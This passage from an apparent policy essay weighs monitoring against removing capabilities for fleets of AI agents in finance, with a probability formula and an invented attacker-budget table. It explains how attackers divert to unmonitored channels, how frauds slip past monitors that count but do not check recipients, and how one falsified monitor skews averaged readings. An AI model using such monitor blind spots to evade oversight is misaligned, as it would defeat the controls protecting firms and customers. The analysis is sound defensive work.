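The case for supervising suppliers and testing firms jointly rests mostly on argument and on incidents such as the CrowdStrike failure. It is still fairly strong, because no firm can do either job alone. The main cost is skilled staff. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a supervisor with conventional tools will miss emerging risks, and say that supervisors should ideally develop their own AI systems. A supervisor that relied on the same commercial models as the banks could miss the same risks they do.

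### Removing a capability or watching its use

Nagaraj and Lee's claim that only prevention works against irreversible harm, which here means taking the dangerous capability away beforehand, goes much further than any of these official papers. They also derive it for a fleet that runs for years. Suppose a fleet of agents commits irreversible acts at random moments, at an average rate of Λ a year. The chance of at least one such act within T years is

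1 − e<sup>−ΛT</sup>.

At a rate of 0.02 a year, the chance over ten years is 18 percent. If the firm removes the ability to commit the act from three-quarters of its agents, and the rate falls in proportion, the chance drops to 5 percent. More monitors, faster checks and stricter alarms leave it at 18 percent, because the formula doesn't depend on them. Monitoring also made no difference in Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, but they had set the timing of the act to be independent of the monitors, so the simulations don't test that assumption.

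Practice gives some support to limiting in advance what an agent can do. Nagaraj and Lee note that trading firms cap the size of an order before it reaches the exchange, rather than relying on noticing an oversized trade afterwards. Operators can likewise give a coding agent read-only access to important files, or prevent a customer-service agent from making payments. An agent that cannot delete a database still cannot delete it when attackers improve, whereas a monitor has to be updated to keep up with them. More capable agents may, however, find new ways to do the same damage.

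Their second argument is that detection can divert an attacker to something worse. An invented example shows how this should affect the way a firm divides its budget. An attacker can use a firm's agent to steal a payment or leak customer records. A theft gains the attacker 10 and costs the firm 10, while a leak gains the attacker 6 and costs the firm 20. Monitors can stop thefts but can't detect leaks. Each unit of money can either stop another 10 percent of thefts or put another 10 percent of the records out of the agent's reach. Putting records out of reach reduces the gain and the cost of a leak in proportion. The attacker makes a fixed number of attempts and always chooses whichever attack pays more.

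| Spent on detection | Spent on removing records | Attacker's gain from theft | Attacker's gain from a leak | Firm's loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 |

Spending 5 on detection alone doubles the firm's loss, because the attacker switches from theft to leaking the records. Moving one unit to prevention keeps the attacker on theft and cuts the loss to 6. But spending all 10 on prevention leaves theft untouched. So even where detection diverts attackers, a firm does best to combine it with prevention rather than give it up.

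The example assumes that the attacker's effort is fixed. If each attempt cost the attacker 7, detection that stopped half the thefts would end the attacks without any spending on prevention, because a theft would bring in only 5 and a leak 6. Criminals who want money are likely to stop when attacks are this expensive. Fixed effort is a better assumption for a saboteur who hardly cares about cost, and it will fit more attackers if AI makes each attempt cheap.

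In the example, it also matters that nobody can watch for leaks. Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitors detect some violations at once, others only later through their effects, and the rest never. If every monitor counts an agent's payments but none checks who receives them, a fraud that leaves the count unchanged goes undetected, however many such monitors the firm adds. One monitor that checks the recipients would reveal it. So whether a channel can be watched often depends on what the firm has chosen to monitor. In the example, a new monitor that stopped half the leaks before any records got out would do as much good as removing half the records.

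Nagaraj and Lee's detection results assume that all the monitors pool what they see, which five separate firms may not be willing to do. An attacker might also control one of the monitors. If the firms average the readings, a single false one can distort the result by any amount. Using the median withstands false readings as long as they make up less than half the total, but detection then takes about 57 percent longer.

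The most important assumption is again that no review can stop the act. Nagaraj and Lee treat the act as instantaneous and assume that monitors cannot affect its rate. This poorly describes an attack that takes several steps, like the one on the five firms. A monitor that catches such an attack at any step before the payment prevents the loss, even if the final transfer is instantaneous.

A firm can also slow the act down. Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can reduce the risk if a payment has to wait before it becomes final. They count the waiting period as prevention because it changes what the agent can do, which makes the claim that only prevention works true partly by definition. The delay and the reviewers would each achieve nothing without the other.

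The formula gives only the chance that at least one irreversible act occurs. If a fleet would commit three such acts on average, that chance is 95 percent. A monitor that detects the first act and then shuts the fleet down doesn't change that chance, but it lowers the average number of acts from 3 to 0.95.

The claim is therefore right about acts that are sudden, permanent and hard to foresee, but too strong about most others. Removing a capability also removes whatever the agent used it for, so the measure does the least harm where the agent hardly needs the capability. The retailer's agent has to pay suppliers every day, but it could do its job without the power to change their account numbers.
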